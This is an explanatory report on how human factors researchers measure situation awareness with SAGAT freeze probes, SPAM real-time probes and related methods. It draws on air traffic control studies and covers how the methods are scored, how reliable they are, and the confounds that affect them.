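# Measuring situation awareness with SAGAT, SPAM and SART

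## What situation awareness is and what a measure of it must show

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is happening in a changing task, what it means and what will happen next. Pilots, drivers, surgeons and power plant operators depend on it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have been trying to measure it since the late 1980s. They usually pause the task to ask people questions, ask questions while the task continues, or have people rate their own awareness.

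Air traffic controllers, for example, must keep aircraft either at least five miles apart horizontally, or at least 1,000 or 2,000 feet apart vertically, depending on altitude. Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload in a Passive Air Traffic Control Task*, showed twenty working controllers replays of 14 real errors in which a colleague had let two aircraft come too close. Each replay covered the ten minutes before the error. The replay stopped and the screen went blank at two points, two minutes before the error and at the moment it happened. Each time, the controllers got a map of the sector with no aircraft on it. They had to mark where the aircraft were, give the altitude, speed and heading of each, and name any pair that had lost separation or would lose it on their current courses.

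The screen showed about 13 aircraft on average, and the controllers put two thirds of them on the map. They gave the correct altitude for 60% of those, the correct heading for 48% and the correct speed for 28%, but they named 86% of the conflicting pairs.

### The three levels

Mica Endsley, the engineer whose model dominates the field, defined situation awareness in 1988 as perceiving the things present in a given area over a given period (Level 1), comprehending what they mean (Level 2), and projecting what they will do in the near future (Level 3). Knowing an aircraft's speed is Level 1, knowing that two aircraft are on converging courses is Level 2, and knowing that they will be too close in two minutes is Level 3. Endsley and Rodgers sorted their questions by level but grouped Levels 2 and 3 together, because a question about a coming conflict draws on both.

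The levels are useful because awareness can fail at one level but not another. In eight of the 14 replays, at least one of the four controllers watching missed the conflict at the moment of the error. In three of those eight, the controllers had both aircraft on their maps but did not see that anything was wrong. In the other five, at least one of the two aircraft was missing from the map. A clearer display might help a controller who has missed an aircraft, but it would do less for one who has seen both and not recognized the conflict.

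An earlier classification by Endsley suggests that most failures of situation awareness occur at Level 1. Among major airline accidents that investigators had attributed to pilot error, 88% involved a problem with situation awareness. Of those problems, 72% were at Level 1, 22% at Level 2 and 6% at Level 3. Endsley used the model to classify failures described in accident reports, so these figures show how the failures are distributed across its levels but can't test the model itself.

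In 10 of the 14 replays, no Atlanta controller named the pair of aircraft involved in the error two minutes before it happened. The ground truth, the record of the actual situation against which an experimenter marks answers, probably explains how the score could still be 86%. The question was about present courses, and several of these errors happened because a controller sent one aircraft up or down into another's path. Before that instruction, there may have been no conflict to name. Endsley and Rodgers also did not count wrongly named pairs, so a controller could have listed many extra pairs without lowering the score. A score of this kind therefore depends on the answer key as well as on the person.

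### What it is distinct from

Mental workload is how much of a person's limited mental capacity a task takes up, whereas situation awareness is what the person knows. Each affects the other. A busy controller has less attention left for keeping up with the traffic, but keeping up is itself work, and sometimes hard work. In the Atlanta study, workload ratings rose significantly between the first stop and the second, while knowledge of the traffic did not change significantly. Across all the stops, controllers who felt busier reported fewer of the aircraft, but felt workload accounted for only about 6% of the variation, compared with 33% for the number of aircraft. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) had people operate unmanned vehicles on an inspection task and found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose.

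Attention helps produce awareness but does not guarantee it. A driver can look straight at a cyclist and not notice them. Decisions come after awareness, and a controller may see a conflict clearly but pick the wrong aircraft to turn. Performance comes later still, and it can fail despite full awareness of the problem. For 12 of the 14 Atlanta errors, investigators had recorded whether the original controller knew what was happening. In eight, the controller did not know. In the other four, the controller saw the error developing but could not prevent it. Performance can also be good when awareness is low. In *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models*, Stanton, Salmon and Walker cite Adams, Tenney and Pew's observation that a pilot in automated flight can perform well with minimal awareness because the autopilot is flying the aircraft.

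### Why automation made it a research problem

The subject grew because of pilots like that one. Someone flying an aircraft by hand has to keep track of its speed and height to fly it. Automation takes over the tasks that kept the person informed and leaves them to watch. This does no harm until the automation fails or hands back control. The person then has seconds to form a picture of the situation, because watching did not require them to maintain one.

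The Atlanta controllers were in roughly this position, because they were watching traffic that somebody else had controlled. Endsley and Rodgers compared them with trainees who had controlled simulated traffic themselves in an earlier study by Mogford and Tansley. The trainees had the heading right for 82% of aircraft, against 48% for the experienced controllers who only watched. For altitude the figures were 73% and 60%, and for speed 53% and 28%. Endsley and Rodgers took this as a warning about designs that leave the controller only monitoring. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different traffic and the Atlanta replays were busier than that centre's normal load. Still, one would expect the Atlanta controllers' greater experience to have given them the advantage.

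A person monitoring a machine may also lack awareness because the machine never supplied the information. At a 1995 conference, whose proceedings were published as *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995), Richard Pew distinguished three kinds of awareness. Ideal awareness matches the real situation perfectly, attainable awareness is the best that a perfect observer could reach with the information available, and actual awareness is what people have. Charles Billings wrote in the same volume that when actual awareness falls short of the attainable, the remedy is better training or a better presentation of the information. When even attainable awareness falls far short of the ideal, the usual cause in complex systems is that the designer left something out, by oversight or to keep the operator from interfering. A wrong answer on a test of awareness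 is therefore not always the operator's fault. An experimenter who marks answers against a complete computer record is comparing people with the ideal, and needs to check separately what they could have known.

### Rival accounts, and whether one person can be the thing measured

There is no agreed definition of situation awareness, and the disagreement bears directly on what a set of questions can capture.

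Nadine Sarter and David Woods at first described situation awareness as knowledge that a person integrates from repeated assessments of the situation. By 1995 they regarded the term as a label for a variety of cognitive processes rather than one thing. Billings took a similar view in a commentary in the 1995 proceedings, arguing that situation awareness is an abstraction and that nobody can measure an abstraction. Billings thought investigators could still measure the processes by which people assess a situation, and the knowledge that results. On this view, an investigator can legitimately ask a controller which aircraft will conflict and treat the answer as evidence of whether the controller knows that. Adding up twelve such answers and calling the total "situation awareness" is harder to defend. It is also circular to explain an error by a loss of awareness when the error is the only sign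 that awareness was lost.

Kip Smith and Peter Hancock based their account of situation awareness on the psychologist Ulric Neisser's perceptual cycle, in which what a person already knows directs where they look and what they do, and what they then find changes what they know. In their account, awareness belongs to the interaction between the person and the world, not wholly to either. A question put to one person can measure what they know at one point in the cycle, but it misses the looking and acting that would have come next, and it misses more if the experimenter has blanked the screen. A controller who does not remember a speed scores zero on that question, even if they would have checked it at the right moment.

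The theory of distributed situation awareness departs furthest from Endsley's. Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon, Guy Walker and others treat awareness as a property of the whole system of people and tools. In a review of the theory, Stanton and colleagues take the system as the unit of analysis and hold that different people and devices have different parts of the relevant information, and that exchanges between them keep the system going. Two pilots who hear the same instruction from the ground should understand it differently, because one is flying and the other is monitoring. Their awareness needs to be compatible rather than identical. The review's example of a breakdown is Air France 447, the airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The aircraft's systems lost the airspeed, the autopilot disconnected in response, and the crew did not know why or what control inputs would help. *Is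 situation awareness all in the mind*, from the same school, compares the system view with two others, which place awareness in the mind or in the objects people use, and favours the system view as the most comprehensive. A companion paper, *Broken components versus broken systems*, states in its subtitle that it is systems, not people, that lose situation awareness.

If that is right, questioning one person measures only one part of the system's awareness. A controller who cannot recall a call sign may sensibly be relying on the label beside the radar blip. To measure the whole system's awareness, an investigator would have to trace what information passed between whom, which no questionnaire for individuals does.

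Stanton and colleagues also object to the "normative" assumption that the recorded situation supplies the right answers. They point out that experts tend to hold leaner mental pictures than novices, so a better picture may match the details on the screen less closely. The 28% for speed would then be a sign of an efficient mental picture. Endsley and Rodgers doubted a similar argument, because earlier studies had found that people actively working a simulation do recall such details. But one of their own results fits the argument rather well. As the number of aircraft rose, accuracy fell on almost everything except the conflicting pairs, as one would expect if controllers gave up detail to keep track of what mattered most.

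Endsley has replied that critics of the three-level model misread it, but researchers can measure situation awareness without settling this dispute. Stanton and colleagues themselves accept that models of individual awareness suit problems that are stable, centred on one person and governed by accepted standards of correct practice. Those are also the conditions under which a question has a right answer. It makes sense to question individuals about knowledge they need to hold themselves, and much work on automation concerns that knowledge.

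### Where the three methods stand

The main methods differ in where the score comes from and when the experimenter collects it. In this report, a score is objective if someone marks an answer against ground truth, and subjective if it is a person's judgement of how aware they or someone else was.

| | During the task | After the task |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | SAGAT (task stopped, displays hidden); SPAM (task running, displays visible) | Questions about the situation at the end of a trial |
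| Subjective | Ratings by an observer as the task unfolds | SART (self-rating) |

SAGAT is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which Endsley and Rodgers adapted for the Atlanta replays. SPAM is the Situation Present Assessment Method, and SART is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique. Some experimenters don't ask people questions, and instead track where they look or observe how well they perform. They must then infer awareness from looking, which comes before it, or from performance, which comes after it.

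### The tests a measure must pass

Sensitivity is a measure's ability to detect a difference in awareness where one exists. If one radar display keeps controllers better informed than another, their scores on the two displays should differ. It is hard to know that the difference is real without a trustworthy measure, so researchers generally use theory to predict which condition should produce better awareness. If the scores do not differ, either the measure or the theory may be wrong.

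Predictive validity is how well scores predict task performance. Air traffic controllers who score higher, for example, should lose separation between aircraft less often. The relationship should not be perfect, because people can see an error coming and fail to stop it, and a measure that tracked performance exactly would be measuring performance rather than situation awareness.

Convergent validity is agreement between measures that are supposed to capture the same thing. Agreement is reassuring only if the measures don't share a flaw, and disagreement does not show which of them is wrong. Discriminant validity means that scores don't reflect something else, such as workload, memory or confidence. A correlation with workload does not by itself show that a measure is invalid, because heavy workload can reduce awareness. A measure is flawed if its scores change with workload when awareness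 has not changed.

A reliable measure gives consistent results. The same awareness should get about the same score on another occasion or from another marker, and questions about the same kind of knowledge should give similar results. This is hard to establish because awareness can change by the minute. A controller's score may drop between two stops in a simulation because the controller has lost track of the traffic, not because the questions are faulty.

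Intrusiveness is the extent to which measuring changes the task, the person's performance or the awareness being measured, and a good measure keeps it low. In the Atlanta replays, the questions could easily have changed the controllers' awareness. The experimenters asked at the first stop which aircraft were going to conflict, so every controller knew what to look for when asked again after two more minutes of replay. Stopping the replay could not disrupt anyone's control of the traffic, since nobody was controlling it.

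## SAGAT: stopping the task to ask questions

Standard SAGAT questions are harder to prepare for than those in the Atlanta replays. An experimenter freezes a simulation at unpredictable moments, blanks the displays, and asks varied questions that can be marked right or wrong. Each question is called a query, and a set of queries asked during a freeze is called a freeze probe. The G in SAGAT stands for "global", because the queries should cover everything the participant needs to know, not just the item that interests the experimenter.

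Endsley developed SAGAT in the late 1980s, and most of its early uses were in fighter aircraft simulators. Researchers have since used it in control rooms, cars and hospitals. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) combines 14 systematic reviews covering more than 477 studies and recommends SAGAT as current best practice, provided that experimenters follow the published procedure.

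### Working out what the person needs to know

Preparing a SAGAT test begins with a goal-directed task analysis, long before any simulation is run. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) describes the usual procedure. An analyst interviews people who know the job and arranges what they say into a hierarchy. It has the operator's goals at the top, then the decisions needed to reach each goal, then the information each decision requires, sorted into perception, comprehension and projection.

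One of an air traffic controller's goals is to prevent collisions, which might require deciding whether to turn a particular aircraft. In Green and colleagues' example, the controller needs to know which aircraft are present and where they are (Level 1), where each intends to go and how the weather affects it (Level 2), and whether its course will cross another's (Level 3).

Starting from goals produces a list of what the controller needs, which stays the same when the display changes and so can be used to compare the current display with a new one. A list based on the current screen would contain whatever its designer chose to show, making it a poor basis for that comparison. The goal-based list can also include information that neither display provides.

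The analysis takes a lot of time. Moens and colleagues report that the published guidance is largely conceptual and ambiguous about how to turn the analysis into queries, so two careful analysts could plausibly end up with different queries.

### Writing the queries

Each piece of required information becomes a query with a definite answer, such as the Atlanta questions about altitude (Level 1) and coming conflicts (mainly Level 3). A Level 2 query might be "Which aircraft have strayed from their assigned routes?"

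There are usually too many queries to ask at one stop. In a chapter of the 1995 proceedings edited by Garland and Endsley, Endsley recommends asking a random selection of them each time. If the queries kept returning to one topic, people would watch it more closely, and the experimenter might mistake that shift of attention for better awareness. An experimenter who wants a particular query at every stop should therefore mix it with random ones from the rest. Experimenters can drop queries that the simulation can't support, such as questions about aircraft malfunctions when nothing in the scenario can break.

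Participants sometimes object that a query is irrelevant to what they are doing. Endsley advises having them answer anyway. The information may still be of secondary importance, or it may seem irrelevant only because they have missed the event that makes it matter. If the experimenter asked only about what was important at that moment, participants would also learn from the questions where to look when the simulation resumed.

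### Freezing the simulation

During a freeze, all participants in a simulation answer the queries at the same time, without talking. The experimenter has told them beforehand to concentrate on their normal task and treat the queries as secondary. They should guess if they are unsure, because experienced people often act on reasonable assumptions, and a guess can show what they would have assumed. The simulation resumes after a set time, whether or not they have finished.

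Moens and colleagues collected the recommended settings from several published protocols. Some of the reasons below come from Endsley's chapter, and the others are likely explanations.

| Setting | Reason |
|---|---|
| No freeze in the first 3 minutes | People need time to build up a picture of the situation |
| Freezes at random times | People prepare for a freeze they can predict |
| Freezes 3 to 6 minutes apart | People need time to get back into the task, and the situation needs time to change |
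| At least two or three freezes per scenario | A single moment may be unusually quiet or busy |
| Each freeze no longer than 2 minutes | The interruption stays short and the knowledge stays fresh |
| About 10 to 15 queries per freeze | This covers all three levels but still fits into two minutes |
| Displays and other cues hidden | People answer from what they know instead of reading it off the screen |
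| Three to five practice trials | Wrong answers then reflect poor awareness, not confusion about the format |

These numbers are only rough guides. Endsley called the original timing rule informal, and it required only one minute between freezes. In one of Endsley's experiments, three freezes in a 15-minute trial caused no apparent trouble. The two-minute limit is also cautious, since people in another experiment could still report what they knew five or six minutes into a freeze. The limit on the number of queries mostly follows from the two-minute limit, because fifteen queries in two minutes leave eight seconds for each. There are separate disputes about whether memory limits the answers in other ways and whether the freezes disturb the task.

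With random timing, few or no freezes may fall in the moments that interest an experimenter most, such as the minute after an alarm. Endsley and Rodgers avoided this by tying both stops to the recorded error, but their stops were then neither random nor three minutes apart. For ordinary SAGAT studies, Endsley suggests keeping the timing random and sorting the answers afterwards by what was happening, which works only if there are enough freezes.

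Experimenters often depart from the procedure. Of 152 studies in a 2021 review by Endsley, only 64 had used SAGAT as intended, with real freezes, separate scores by query or level, and an adequate sample. Some of the others asked their questions only at the end of the trial. The scoping review *‘Situation awareness’ in midwifery practice* included six primary studies, only two of which tried to measure awareness. One followed SAGAT closely, while the other based its questions on a goal-directed task analysis but asked them all after the simulation. Questions at the end can still be useful, but they test what people remember of a finished episode.

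### Marking the answers

The simulator logs the true value of every relevant variable at the moment of the freeze, and these values determine whether each answer is right. Numerical answers count as right if they fall within a tolerance band, such as Endsley's example of within 10 miles per hour of the true groundspeed. If the simulator has no record of the answer to a Level 2 or Level 3 query, such as whether an enemy aircraft is a threat, an experienced observer with access to all the information supplies it. A query left blank counts as wrong, but one that the experimenter did not ask at that stop is not scored.

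The basic result is the percentage of correct answers to each query in each condition. Endsley reported that 30 to 60 answers per query for each design had been enough in earlier studies where the same people tried every design.

### A worked example

In an invented example, twenty controllers each use two radar displays. Display A prints altitudes in large digits, and Display B draws a line ahead of each aircraft to show where it is going. The experimenter freezes the task three times with each display, so every query gets 60 answers per display. When asked for the altitude of a marked aircraft, the controllers answer correctly 45 times (75%) with Display A and 33 times (55%) with Display B.

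Now suppose that another query asks which two aircraft will conflict next, and the result is reversed, with 33 right answers for Display A and 45 for Display B. Each display then has a total of 78 right answers out of 120 across the two queries. An experimenter who reported only the totals would conclude that the displays were equally good, but each is better for a different purpose, and a designer might want to combine them. This is why the published protocols advise against adding up scores across levels.

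The 20-point gap in the altitude scores is also less certain than it looks. A simple statistical test that treats the 120 altitude answers as independent gives a p-value of about 0.02, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the displays were equally good. But the answers came from 20 people, and a controller who ignores altitudes at one freeze will probably ignore them at the next. In the extreme case, each controller gets all three answers right with a given display or all three wrong. The 45 right answers with Display A then come from 15 controllers, and the 33 with Display B come from 11. At best for Display A, four controllers did better with A and none did better with B. A fair coin lands heads four times out of four about 6% of the time, and lands on the same side all four times 12.5% of the time, so in this case the same percentages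 are rather weak evidence of a difference between the displays.

Real answers fall somewhere between fully independent and fully repetitive. The simplest remedy is to give each controller a score out of three for each display and compare the 20 pairs of scores. A statistical model that includes differences between people also accounts for the dependence between answers, in more detail. More freezes give a better estimate of what each person knows, but they can't make up for testing too few people.

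Guessing also inflates scores, especially when a query has only two possible answers. Suppose the 75% and 55% had come from a yes-or-no query, and that everyone who did not know the answer guessed at random. Half of those guesses would be right, so if *k* is the share of occasions on which people knew the answer, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. A score of 75% then means they knew the answer 50% of the time, and a score of 55% means they knew it only 10% of the time. With four equally tempting options, the same scores would correspond to about 67% and 40%.

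### Separating knowledge from a tendency to say yes

The correction for guessing assumes that people who don't know the answer say yes and no equally often, but many favor one answer. Some accept nearly everything that sounds plausible, while others reject anything they have not checked. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s to study how people detect faint signals, can separate this bias toward yes or no from knowledge.

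The experimenter presents some true statements about the situation and some false ones. Accepting a true statement is a hit, and accepting a false one is a false alarm. The usual index of how well someone tells them apart is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal, bell-shaped curve. A proportion of 0.5 becomes 0, higher proportions become positive numbers and lower ones negative. Someone who accepts true and false statements equally often has a d′ of 0.

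Two hypothetical operators each judge 20 true and 20 false statements. The first accepts 16 of the true ones and 4 of the false ones, for a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, so d′ = 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. The second accepts 18 of the true statements but also 12 of the false ones, for rates of 0.9 and 0.6, so d′ = 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03. The second operator recognizes more of the true statements but is worse at telling true from false.

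An operator who accepts every true statement has a hit rate of 1, and z of 1 is infinite, so the analyst has to adjust the figures by some convention, and the choice affects the result. Perfect rates are common with only a dozen queries at a freeze. An alternative index, A′, avoids this problem. It usually runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination, although it can fall below 0.5 if someone accepts more false statements than true ones. A′ is 0.88 and 0.77 for the two operators, which ranks them in the same order as d′.

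### SACRI, QUASA and SALSA

Researchers have adapted SAGAT to jobs where its usual queries or scoring did not fit well. Several variants use signal detection, but they don't all use the same index.

| Method | What people do | How the experimenter scores it |
|---|---|---|
| SAGAT | Answer queries about the current situation | Percentage right for each query |
| SACRI | Say whether plant readings have risen, fallen or stayed the same | A′, with a separate index of response bias |
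| QUASA | Judge statements true or false and rate their confidence | d′, with β for response bias |
| QASA | The same as QUASA | A′, with B″ for response bias |
| SALSA | Reproduce details of the air traffic | Rate of correct reproduction, with attention to relevance |

SACRI, the Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory, is for nuclear power plants. Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø described it in the Garland and Endsley proceedings. They worked at Halden in Norway with a simulator based on a reactor at Loviisa in Finland. A plant operator rarely needs to know the exact water level in a vessel but needs to know whether it is drifting. The queries therefore ask how each of 35 readings has changed recently, how it compares with normal, and how it will change in the next few minutes. That gives 105 queries. At each freeze, a computer picks 12 of them while the operators face away from the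 displays.

Collier and Follesø compared the answers with the simulator's logs. Reporting a significant drift that had occurred was a hit, and reporting one that had not was a false alarm. This scoring suits a job in which operators must notice change without raising needless alarms. But operators choose between "increase", "same" and "decrease", and the four outcomes distinguish only drift from no drift, so it is unclear how to mark an operator who notices that a level has changed but gets the direction wrong.

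In *Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)*, McGuinness (2004) adds a measure of how far people trust what they know. McGuinness tried the method in a two-week military planning exercise in 2003, with 58 players in five countries. Every two hours, the players stopped to judge five statements about a fictional crisis and rate their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale. They had to answer without consulting each other or the database.

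One national team accepted 81% of the true statements, compared with an average of 68% for the other four, but it also accepted 45% of the false statements, the highest false-alarm rate of any team. Its d′ was similar to the others', which all fell between 1.1 and 1.3, so its high hit rate reflected a greater readiness to say "true" rather than greater knowledge. It was also the least confident team and underestimated its own accuracy the most. Because half the statements were false, the percentage of right answers, about 71% for every team, would have led to the same conclusion about knowledge, but it would not have explained the high hit rate as signal detection did.

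Edgar, Catherwood and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA)*, use the name QUASA for the version scored with d′ and QASA for the version scored with A′. They prefer A′ because it works better with small samples and is closer to an ordinary percentage, though they concede that no available index is perfect. They also regard 20 statements per scenario as the absolute minimum, because with fewer, one or two answers can change the result substantially. Experimenters can present QASA statements during a freeze, while the task runs or afterwards, so two studies that both report QASA scores may have used different procedures.

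SALSA addresses a different problem, which is that SAGAT treats the list of things worth knowing as fixed throughout the task. What a controller needs to know changes with the traffic. For example, an aircraft that is leaving the sector with nothing near it may need no further thought. In a study of controllers planning across several sectors, Hauß, Gauss and Eyferth asked controllers to reproduce elements of the traffic, as in SAGAT, and then asked experts to watch a replay and rate how relevant each element had been.

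Counting only the aircraft that mattered can change a score a lot. Suppose a controller correctly reports six of ten aircraft, which SAGAT would usually mark as 60%. If experts judge that only four of the ten mattered at that moment, and the controller reported all four, the controller knew everything necessary. This partly answers the objection that expert controllers keep less in mind than novices. But it also makes SAGAT more likely to miss real gaps in awareness, because the answer key now depends partly on experts' ratings, and experts watching a replay may dismiss an aircraft that a prudent controller should have kept in mind.

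### What rests on judgment

SAGAT scores are objective, but the result can depend on which queries the experimenter chooses. In the invented example, an experimenter who asked only about altitude would have preferred Display A, while one who asked only about conflicts would have preferred Display B. Moens and colleagues recommend that researchers always publish their queries so that readers can see what a score covers. They also suspect that published studies use better queries than unpublished studies or everyday practice. If so, SAGAT works less well in ordinary use than the published evidence suggests.

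Scores also depend on how much error the experimenter tolerates. A controller who is 12 miles per hour out on a groundspeed is wrong if the tolerance is 10 and right if it is 15. The tolerance should depend on how much precision the job requires, but there is rarely an exact figure for that. True-or-false statements raise a similar problem, because the experimenter has to decide how far a false statement should be from the truth. Edgar and colleagues suggest asking experts. If an expert says a pilot should know their height to within 50 metres, a false statement can be 51 metres out. That follows the expert's rule but makes the question very hard. A statement 500 metres out would be much easier to reject, so the same pilot would get a higher score.

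Edgar and colleagues also show how much can go wrong in writing the statements. A senior fire officer wrote 42 statements about a simulated factory fire and explained why each mattered. One was that the factory had an asbestos roof, which affects both the danger to crews and whether they can collapse the roof to fight the fire. Two firefighters then rated the importance of every statement, and 35 others took the test. Only about 10% gave the "right" answer to the statement that there was "only a small amount of storage", whereas guessing would have given 50%. The firefighters had probably seen the storage but disagreed with the officer about what counted as small. The researchers removed that statement and ten more that the raters had disagreed about or thought unimportant.

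This sort of checking is worth doing, but preferably on a pilot group, because dropping queries after seeing the main results makes it easy to keep the ones that favour the expected answer, even unintentionally. McGuinness's team checked the wording in advance by asking people who knew nothing about the exercise to guess which statements were true, then rewrote any whose wording revealed the answer.

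### How consistent the scores are

Researchers know little about SAGAT's reliability, even though they use it widely. One review in Moens and colleagues' collection looked for evidence of reliability in five studies and found it in only two. That evidence was favourable but of low quality. Another review reported a study with nursing students in which Cronbach's alpha ranged from .373 to .723. None of the reviews reported reliability evidence for the SAGAT variants.

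Alpha is high when people who do well on one query also do well on the others, and researchers often want at least .70. Most of the range from the nursing study is below that. For a set of 12 queries, alphas of .373 and .723 would correspond to average correlations between queries of about .05 and .18. Edgar and colleagues got −0.01 from their firefighters on an equivalent index for right-or-wrong items, which means that those who did well on one statement were generally no more likely to do well on another.

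A low alpha may not be a fault. Items on an arithmetic test should correlate because they all draw on the same skill, but knowledge of different parts of a situation may not. Attention is limited, so a controller who has been watching altitudes may know less about speeds. Collier and Follesø found no significant correlations between scores for the past, present and future in SACRI, and took this as a sign that the three were separate parts of awareness. The study had only six people, though, so the scores could also just have been noisy. If the parts are separate, a low alpha doesn't mean the individual queries are bad, but it is one more reason not to add them into a single score.

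Testing the same people twice would be more informative, though the evidence from such tests is even weaker. Endsley's 1995 chapter cites high reliability in a study by Endsley and Bolstad, but only four people took part in its two sets of trials. Even a larger study would be hard to interpret, because awareness changes. Gary Reid described a similar problem with a workload scale in the same proceedings. A volunteer gave a laboratory task much higher workload ratings on Monday than on the previous Friday, after spending the weekend ill in bed. The scale might have been unreliable, or the task might have been harder because the volunteer was unwell.

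These gaps matter less for comparing displays than for judging individuals. Sixty answers from 20 people can reveal a fairly large difference between two designs, because much of the random error averages out. One person who answers a query at three freezes can score only 0, 1, 2 or 3, and one lucky guess raises their score by a third of the scale. Nobody has shown that such scores are consistent enough to decide which controllers are fit to work.

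## SPAM: asking questions while the task continues

Francis Durso, a psychologist then at the University of Oklahoma, and colleagues developed the Situation Present Assessment Method, or SPAM, in which the task keeps running and the displays stay visible. The experimenter asks one question at a time, called a real-time probe, and measures how long the person takes to answer. A controller therefore gets credit for being able to find a fact on the screen in a second, which they would not get in a SAGAT freeze.

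### Knowing where to look

Durso's team first used the method with chess players, in a study published in 1995. Durso, Hackworth and colleagues then applied it to air traffic control in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance* (1999), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Citing Endsley and Rodgers, they noted that controllers sometimes do surprisingly badly on SAGAT questions about information that is normally in front of them. Their example is an aircraft's call sign, which a controller with good awareness may only need to know where to find.

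When the displays are visible, almost anyone can find the right answer eventually, so accuracy is no longer a very useful measure. Response time should be more useful. Someone who remembers the fact can answer at once, someone who knows where to look takes slightly longer, and someone who has lost track of the aircraft has to search for it. This fits Smith and Hancock's account of awareness as a cycle of knowing and looking.

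SAGAT and SPAM also use different kinds of questions. A SAGAT query might be about an aircraft's altitude, while a SPAM query is more likely to be about which of two aircraft is higher. Strybel, Vu and colleagues (2008) explain in *Assessing the Situation Awareness of Pilots Engaged in Self Spacing* that such comparisons are thought to be closer to how controllers picture traffic. SPAM queries can also be about the past.

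Writing SPAM questions takes much the same preparation as writing SAGAT questions. *Situational Awareness Prediction for Remote Tower Controllers* (2025) studied controllers who manage an airport from a distance. It broke their job into steps, labelled each step as perception, comprehension or projection, and used questions written to match.

### One query from call to answer

In their 1999 study, Durso and colleagues used SPAM with twelve air traffic control instructors, who averaged almost 19 years' experience. Each instructor controlled simulated traffic for 30 minutes and received six queries in that time.

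Each query began with a call on the controller's landline. The controllers knew that all their calls would come over this line and that some would be from the experimenters, who called themselves "CAMI center", so they could not tell from the ring whether a query was waiting. They picked up when they were ready. The experimenter then read out a question, such as "Which has the lower altitude, TWA799 or AAL957?", and started a timer, which stopped when the controller answered the question. Each of the six questions had two possible answers. Three were about the present and three about the future, such as whether two named aircraft would get in each other's way.

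This procedure produces two times, which researchers usually interpret differently.

| | Starts when | Ends when | Usual interpretation | Average in the 1999 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to accept | The phone rings | The controller picks up | Workload | Almost 10 seconds |
| Time to answer | The experimenter asks the question | The controller answers | Awareness | About 4 seconds |

The idea is that a busy controller will let the phone ring until they have time for a question. The time they take to answer the question after picking up should then depend only on what they know.

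Other experimenters have adapted the call to the task being studied. Strybel and colleagues tested 13 pilots in a simulated descent towards Dallas-Fort Worth airport, in which each pilot had to end up ten miles behind an assigned aircraft. Every two minutes, a message with a sound alert asked whether the pilot was ready for a question. The question appeared only after the pilot accepted.

### Turning times into a score

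Response times are hard to interpret without accuracy. A controller who has no idea which aircraft is lower can guess after two seconds and will be right half the time. If the analyst averages the times of only the right answers, as is common, these lucky guesses look like excellent awareness. Durso's controllers were quite accurate, especially on questions about the present, so guessing was probably not a serious problem there, though it would matter more with novices.

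Response times are also skewed, because an answer takes at least a second or so but can take much longer. Suppose a controller answers five questions in 3, 3, 4, 4 and 16 seconds. The average is 6 seconds, longer than four of the five times. Strybel and colleagues took the logarithm of each time before analysing them, which reduces the effect of the slowest answers. In this example, averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 4.7 seconds.

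SPAM also collects fewer answers than SAGAT, because its questions must be asked one at a time with gaps between them. Strybel's pilots answered 16 questions in each SAGAT run, in two batches of eight, but only one every two minutes in a SPAM run. The 1999 study collected six answers per controller, which is very little for judging anyone's awareness. Durso and colleagues found no significant correlations among the SPAM scores, such as the times for present and future questions. But with twelve people, a correlation has to reach about .58 to be significant, so they could easily have missed moderate relationships. None of the reviews that Moens and colleagues collected reported evidence on the reliability of real-time probes.

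### Two explanations for one slow answer

The main objection to SPAM is that a busy person may answer slowly even when they are well informed. The question arrives while they are doing something else, so they have to divide their attention or finish one task first, and the response time includes that delay. An analyst who treats the whole response time as a sign of poor awareness is partly measuring workload.

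A hypothetical controller usually takes 4 seconds to say which of two aircraft is lower, but once takes 7. They may have lost track of one aircraft and had to search the screen for it. Or they may have known where both were, but a pilot called just after they picked up the phone and they dealt with that call first.

| Seconds spent | Usual answer | Lost track of an aircraft | Knew, but was busy |
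|---|---|---|---|
| Taking in the question | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dealing with the pilot's call | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Finding the altitudes | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Saying the answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 7 | 7 |

Two controllers can take the same total time to answer a question correctly, one because the information is hard to find and the other because of other work. The experimenter records only the total time and a correct answer for each. The first controller might need a better display, while the second might just need less to do.

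Letting people accept the question when they are ready removes only some of this problem, because the traffic keeps moving after they accept, and a controller may accept out of politeness while still busy. The time to accept does not settle which explanation is right, either. Taking 20 seconds to accept instead of the usual 10 suggests a high workload, but someone who has lost track of the traffic is often busy because they are trying to catch up.

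SAGAT is less vulnerable to this problem because people don't have to control traffic while answering. Heavy workload before a freeze can still leave them knowing less, which is a real loss of awareness.

### Choosing when to be measured

Postponing a question can also make awareness look better than it is. Moens and colleagues report Endsley's argument that people can put off a SPAM question until their workload drops, so the answers come disproportionately from easier moments. With SAGAT, participants cannot choose when the task freezes.

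Suppose a controller gets eight questions, four in quiet moments and four in busy ones, and takes 3 seconds to answer when it is quiet and 7 when it is busy. If they accept each question immediately, they average 5 seconds. If they postpone three of the four busy questions until things calm down, they answer seven questions in 3 seconds each and one in 7, for an average of 3.5 seconds. Their score improves by 30% although they know no more about the situation.

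Postponing questions can even reverse a comparison between two displays. Suppose a better display cuts the answer time in busy moments from 7 seconds to 5 and makes controllers comfortable enough to accept every question immediately. They average 4 seconds. Controllers with the worse display average 3.5 seconds because they postponed most of their hard questions, so they appear better informed.

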